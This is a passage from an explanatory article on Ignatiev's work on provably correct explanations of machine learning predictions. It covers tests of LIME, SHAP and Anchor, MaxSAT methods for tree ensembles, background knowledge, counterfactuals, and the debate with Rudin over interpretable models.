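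The lending results are a clear exception, apparently because the explanations are so short. Proved explanations for lending averaged only 1.4 features, and Anchor's averaged 1.3. One feature is often enough to determine the prediction, and Anchor usually finds it. For German credit, Anchor's explanations averaged 2.2 features, while the proved explanations they were compared with averaged 9.0.

In these percentages, an explanation counts as incorrect if it has a single counterexample, even if it holds for nearly every other input. The 99.4% for recidivism means that almost none of Anchor's explanations held for every input.

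The comparison also depends on how the researchers turned each explainer's output into a set of features. Anchor already outputs a set. LIME and SHAP score each feature's influence on the prediction, so someone has to decide how many features to count. LIME has a setting for this number, and Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the size of a proved explanation for the same input. LIME's explanations therefore had enough features but often included the wrong ones. The test is still strict, since a single wrong feature can make an explanation fail.

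Ignatiev's paper gives no rule for SHAP. *XReason*, the group's program for these checks, does not limit the size of SHAP's explanations by default, according to its documentation. Larger sets would be more likely to hold but also more likely to include unnecessary features. This fits the German results, where the 37% of SHAP's explanations that held all contained features that could be dropped. Without the rule, the SHAP figures are the hardest of the three to interpret. The top-scoring features in LIME and SHAP are also not meant to guarantee a prediction, so the test is fairest to Anchor, whose rules are meant to be sufficient.

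The solver can also repair a faulty explanation. The deletion algorithm frees the features outside the explanation first, to keep as much of the original as possible. For the pit viper, it keeps "no milk" and "no fins" from Anchor's rule. Repairs took less than half a second on average, except on the German data, where they took about eight seconds.

### Is local validity enough?

One objection to these tests is that heuristic explainers are only meant to describe the model's behaviour near one input, and the toad is too far from the pit viper to count. Anchor's developers define an anchor as a rule that holds "locally", and they estimate each rule's precision, the share of matching inputs that get the same class.

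*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, a 2019 paper by Narodytska, Shrotri, Ignatiev and colleagues, checked these estimates using binarized neural networks and a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. A rule's precision is the number of matching inputs that get the predicted class divided by the number of all matching inputs. The paper measured this for 300 inputs from each of three datasets, first over the whole feature space and then only over inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule. The averages below are from Ignatiev.

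| Dataset | Anchor's estimate | Whole feature space | Near the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Anchor did better near the input, as the objection predicts, but still fell short of both its own estimates and its 0.95 target. This is better evidence against Anchor than the search for single counterexamples, because it allows for rare exceptions, but it is not conclusive. The counts are approximate, although Narodytska and colleagues report that the error is small in practice. A user may not consider an input nearby if it differs in half of the remaining features. The count also weights every possible input equally, which could explain part of the gap if Anchor's samples resemble real data more closely.

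In a short reply to the objection, Ignatiev doubts that an explanation valid only around one input is of much use to a human decision maker. He has a point, since readers can't tell from Anchor's rule about hair, milk, teeth and fins where it stops applying. But he offers no evidence from users, and someone who only wants to understand one decision may not need the rule to hold for other animals, such as toads.

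He also points out that formal methods do not have to cover the entire feature space. If only some inputs matter, the solver can prove that the explanation holds for those, but someone has to describe them precisely enough for the solver to use.

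## Objections to formal explanations and the work that responds to them

Even people who accept that LIME, SHAP and Anchor sometimes give wrong explanations may doubt that proofs are a better option. Proofs may take too long to compute, cover inputs that never occur or give people too little information, and a simpler model might make them unnecessary. Much of Ignatiev's research at Monash responds to these objections.

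### Speed and scale

In the first experiments, explaining how a network with at most 20 hidden neurons classified an image took about 53 seconds. Models in everyday use are far larger, and the computation a proof needs can rise steeply with model size. If proofs only work on small models, most people will have to use sampled explanations despite their faults.

At Monash, Ignatiev worked mainly on tree ensembles, which *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes as among the most general and accurate machine learning methods. A single tree is easy to encode in logic because it consists of yes-or-no questions, but adding up the trees' scores for each class is hard. Earlier encodings expressed these sums as linear constraints that slowed the solver down. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues,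 AAAI 2022) turned the sums into a MaxSAT problem instead.

The hard clauses describe the trees. The thresholds in the trees divide each feature's range into intervals, and the model treats all values within an interval alike, so one true-or-false variable per interval is enough. Further variables record which leaf each tree reaches. The soft clauses are weighted by the leaves' scores. To test whether some fixed feature values guarantee the prediction, the program uses RC2 to find, for each rival class, the largest lead that class could have over the predicted class. If that lead is negative for every rival, the fixed values guarantee the prediction. The deletion algorithm runs this test once per feature.

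Their example is a model that identifies iris species using two small trees per species. For a flower with petals 1.4 cm long, the model predicts setosa with a score of 0.723. Fixing only the petal length keeps setosa's score at 0.723, because its trees test nothing else. Versicolor can then reach at most 0.641 and virginica stays at −0.416, so the petal length is a complete explanation of the prediction.

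This method was at least as fast as earlier formal explainers on a wide range of datasets. In the 2024 PySAT paper, Ignatiev and colleagues compared it with one of PySAT's attached Python engines, which compares the classes' totals directly. They explained 3,755 predictions by models with 50 trees per class. MaxSAT was the fastest overall at finding one explanation, while the engine's times varied more and got worse as the models grew. The engine tended to be faster at listing 100 explanations, even though the solver called it hundreds of thousands of times per prediction.

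*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports more recent timings, measured on a laptop with 21 datasets. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) also reports newer timings, and its experiments include models trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Model | Data | Average time per explanation |
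|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 50 per class | Tables with 7–60 features | 1.5 seconds |
| Neural networks, 273–1,121 parameters | Tables with 7–60 features | 0.24 seconds |
| Boosted trees | MNIST images | Over 3,000 seconds |
| Rule ensembles, more accurate | MNIST images | About 1,000 seconds |
| Rule ensembles, less accurate | MNIST images | About 25 seconds |

A rule ensemble adds up scores from if-then rules instead of trees. The number of paths in a tree can grow exponentially with its depth, whereas the developer sets the number of rules in advance. The largest ensembles that Hu and colleagues explained had around 20,000 rules. Their method also gives the solver an easier problem, because it only has to check whether another class's score can reach the predicted class's score, rather than find the most it could exceed it by. Much of the gain, though, comes from replacing the model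 with one that is easier to explain.

Neural networks remain the main gap. Marques-Silva sees no observable improvement since 2019 in computing full abductive explanations for them. Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and others have worked on an alternative kind of explanation that guarantees the prediction only for inputs within a set distance of the original. Computing these explanations is similar to checking a network for adversarial examples, so existing tools for that task can help. However, they lack the guarantee over the entire feature space that Ignatiev called for in 2020.

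Many explanation problems are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves them unless P equals NP. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found an exception for global explanations, which identify the features that determine a model's predictions on average across inputs. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a minimal global explanation can be found in polynomial time, even for neural networks and tree ensembles. The same task for a single prediction is NP-hard. Ignatiev's explanations are for single predictions, such as the rejection of a loan application, so the exception does not help compute them.

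NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the timings show that solvers often run much faster than that on tabular data, such as credit records. Ignatiev and his co-authors have largely answered the objection for tree ensembles on such data, but not for images. A network with 1,121 parameters is also tiny by current standards.

### Inputs that cannot occur

The feature space contains every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a husband who has never married. A proof has to cover them all, so an explanation may include some features only to rule out impossible combinations. Contrastive explanations can instead be too short, because the change they describe may lead to an impossible combination. This objection also casts doubt on the tests of LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which counted an explanation as wrong if it had any counterexample, even an impossible one.

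Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, accept most of this. Their solution is to add background knowledge, a formula φ that describes which inputs are possible. The condition for an abductive explanation becomes

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → (φ(x) → κ(x) = κ(v))

An input that violates φ no longer counts as a counterexample.

The program learns φ from the training data. It ignores the class column, treats each feature in turn as the thing to predict, and uses MaxSAT to list short rules that have no exceptions in the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". With rules limited to five conditions, it found about 2,000 per dataset on average. The rules were over 99% accurate on average on held-out test data.

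The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for boosted trees, before and after adding the rules.

| Dataset | Abductive, before | Abductive, after | Contrastive, before | Contrastive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Heuristic explanations were also correct more often when the rules were taken into account. Across 62 versions of 24 datasets, the share of correct explanations for boosted trees rose from 13.9% to 73.0% for Anchor, from 38.3% to 60.6% for LIME, and from 72.9% to 93.8% for SHAP. For LIME and SHAP, Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose score favoured the prediction. This produced large sets, and most of the correct explanations contained features that could be dropped. Even so, many of the errors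 in the earlier tests evidently depended on inputs that the data gives no reason to expect.

The weak point is the rules. One example in the paper uses the rule that a man whose relationship is "not in family" must be separated. This fits the six people in the example's data, but a man who has never married could also live apart from any family. A real person can easily break one of 2,000 rules, and the guarantee then no longer covers that person. The program can list the rules an explanation relied on, so that a user can reject a bad one. This is a sensible safeguard, but it requires someone who knows the subject to check the rules.

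Another response is to require only that the prediction hold with high probability, such as 95%. Ignatiev has also co-written work on this approach. These explanations are harder to compute. One pass of the deletion algorithm is no longer enough, because fixing another feature can lower the probability that the prediction holds. Bassan and colleagues note that finding a minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard even for a decision tree, while finding a minimal strict explanation takes polynomial time.

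### What a set of features leaves out

A list such as "income, debts" doesn't show which feature matters more, how far each value could move or what an applicant should do next. SHAP's bar chart of scores may be unreliable, but it at least ranks the features. A user who sees only one of a prediction's explanations also can't tell how typical it is.

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey responded with formal feature attribution. A feature's score is the share of the prediction's abductive explanations that contain it:

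score(i) = (number of abductive explanations containing i) / (number of abductive explanations)

In the two-integer example, where a = 3 and b = 2, the explanations are {a} and {b}, so each feature scores 1/2. Computing exact scores requires a complete list of explanations, which can be very long. In 2024 the three, with Graham Farr, published a method that gives an early estimate and keeps improving it while it runs.

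Formal feature attribution scores have a clear meaning, but so do other measures of importance. Marques-Silva favours a measure based on Shapley values, the method of sharing credit behind SHAP. His version gives credit to the feature that completes a guarantee of the prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be fixed. For the loan applicant with a steady income, no debts and a home, the two abductive explanations are income with no debts, and income with the home. Formal feature attribution gives income 1 and the other two features 1/2 each, while the Shapley version gives income 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Income therefore counts for twice as much as the home on the first measure and four times as much on the second. Both calculations are exact, but logic cannot establish which better matches what people mean by importance.

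Izza, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva presented inflated explanations at AAAI in 2024. These replace each single value with the widest set of values that preserves the guarantee, which shows how far the value could move. In the two-integer example, "a = 3" becomes "a is at least 1", and "b = 2" becomes "b is at least 1".

A model can still have several inflated explanations, because it may have several abductive ones and because widening one feature's range can leave less room to widen another's. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (IJCAI 2025), Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues choose the one that covers the most of the feature space. Suppose a takes integer values from −5 to 5 and b from −1 to 9. Then "a is at least 1" covers 5 of 11 values and "b is at least 1" covers 9 of 11, so the second is more general. Marques-Silva notes that MaxSAT solvers can also do this search.

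In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues proposed formal counterfactuals to show applicants what they can do to change a model's decision. A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some new values of its features would change the decision, while a formal counterfactual gives those values and lists what must stay the same. For example, an applicant with a steady income, debts and no home would learn that the model will approve them if they pay off their debts and keep their income, whether or not they own a home.

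Finding one took 2.1 seconds on average for boosted trees. It changed about two features and held about eight others fixed. In 87% of cases it required no more changes than an alternative input suggested by DiCE, a popular tool whose suggestions carry no guarantee about any other input. However, the definition allows changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

Ignatiev and his co-authors have shown that they can compute richer explanations, but no study appears to have tested whether any of these explanations help people. The papers measure size, coverage and computing time, and Yu and colleagues say only that shorter explanations are "presumably easier to interpret". The nearest evidence, cited by Bassan and colleagues, comes from studies of explanations without proofs. In those studies, explanations that state conditions, such as Anchor's rules, helped people predict a model's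 behaviour better than importance scores did. If the same holds for formal explanations, adding ranges may be better than adding feature scores.

### Simple models instead of explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She argues that an explanation produced by a second, simpler model can't be fully faithful to the original, because if it were, nobody would need the original. She also argues that simple models are often just as accurate on structured data, such as criminal or medical records. The first argument doesn't apply to formal explanations, because they are exact, but the second does. A proof about one prediction doesn't show how the rest of the model works, whereas a person can read a short list of rules in full and object to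 any of them before the model is used.

A good deal of Ignatiev's work fits Rudin's programme. From 2018 he and his co-authors used SAT to learn small decision trees and decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. In a decision set, the rule that makes a prediction also explains it. Earlier methods first minimised the number of rules, which could produce a few very long ones. Yu, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Pierre Le Bodic instead minimised the total number of conditions, in the paper that won a best paper award at CP 2020. Their program uses a SAT solver to check whether any decision set of a given size fits the training data, and raises the size until one does. A variant uses MaxSAT to accept some errors to get a smaller model.

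This approach became slow on larger datasets. In 2021 Ignatiev, Edward Lam, Stuckey and Marques-Silva split the task in two, first listing good individual rules and then choosing the smallest collection that covers the data. Later work used the rule-listing method to learn background knowledge.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev replied to Rudin's position in 2023 with *No Silver Bullet: Interpretable ML Models Must Be Explained*. Their main evidence is about decision trees, the standard example of an interpretable model. People usually explain a tree's prediction by listing the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to the answer, but that path can include conditions that make no difference to the prediction.

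For example, the smallest tree for the loan model asks about income, then debts, then, for applicants with debts, home ownership. The path for an applicant with a steady income, debts and a home includes all three answers. But the income and the home are enough for approval, because the model would also approve the same person without debts. Someone reading the path might still think that the debts helped.

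Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation it contains, even in the smallest possible tree, and that only a very restricted class of functions can be represented by trees with no redundancy. They also found redundant paths in trees from several learning programs, including ones that guarantee an optimal tree, and in trees printed in textbooks and surveys. Their algorithms remove the redundancy in polynomial time, and in practice almost instantly.

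The path also depends on how the tree is arranged. If the loan tree tested home ownership before debts, the same applicant's path would contain only income and home ownership. An abductive explanation depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for both trees. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) addresses how to recognise trees that differ in form but always make the same predictions.

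The evidence that decision tree paths mislead is strong, but it doesn't refute Rudin. Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees are not interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. A reader may still understand a small tree despite a redundant condition, and can check a tree with three questions without a solver. Marques-Silva goes too far when he writes that proposals to use interpretable models have been "largely discredited". Whether simple models are accurate enough is a separate question. Hu and colleagues say that such models generally predict less well, which is a reason to keep using complex models but not a flaw in the simple ones.

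The two positions can also be combined. Proofs take the least computation for simple models, and removing redundant conditions makes these models easier to read. Someone facing a high-stakes decision could choose a simple model, as Rudin recommends, and use Ignatiev's methods to explain its predictions.

### Neuro-symbolic systems

Some tasks cannot be done by a simple model alone. A system that reads handwritten numbers and then calculates with them needs a neural network for the images, but ordinary rules can do the arithmetic. In 2024 Ignatiev, Stuckey and colleagues proposed a way to explain such neuro-symbolic systems in two stages. The first stage explains the symbolic part, treating the network's outputs as the input features. The second stage separately explains each network output that appears in the first explanation, and skips the rest.

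Suppose a network classifies three images as 0, 7 and 4, and the symbolic part multiplies these digits to get 0. The first digit alone guarantees the answer, so the first stage returns "the first digit is 0". The second stage then looks for pixels in the first image that guarantee the network classifies it as 0. It can ignore the other two images, which saves time and keeps the explanation short.

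If the pixels guarantee the network's reading and the reading guarantees the answer, then the pixels guarantee the answer. However, the combined explanation is not always minimal for the whole system. For example, if the symbolic part only checks whether a number is even, an explanation of why the network read a 4 may include pixels that only distinguish a 4 from an 8. The second stage also still requires proofs about a neural network. Splitting the task makes each network smaller and reduces the number of outputs to explain, but a guarantee over all possible images would remain infeasible for a large vision network.
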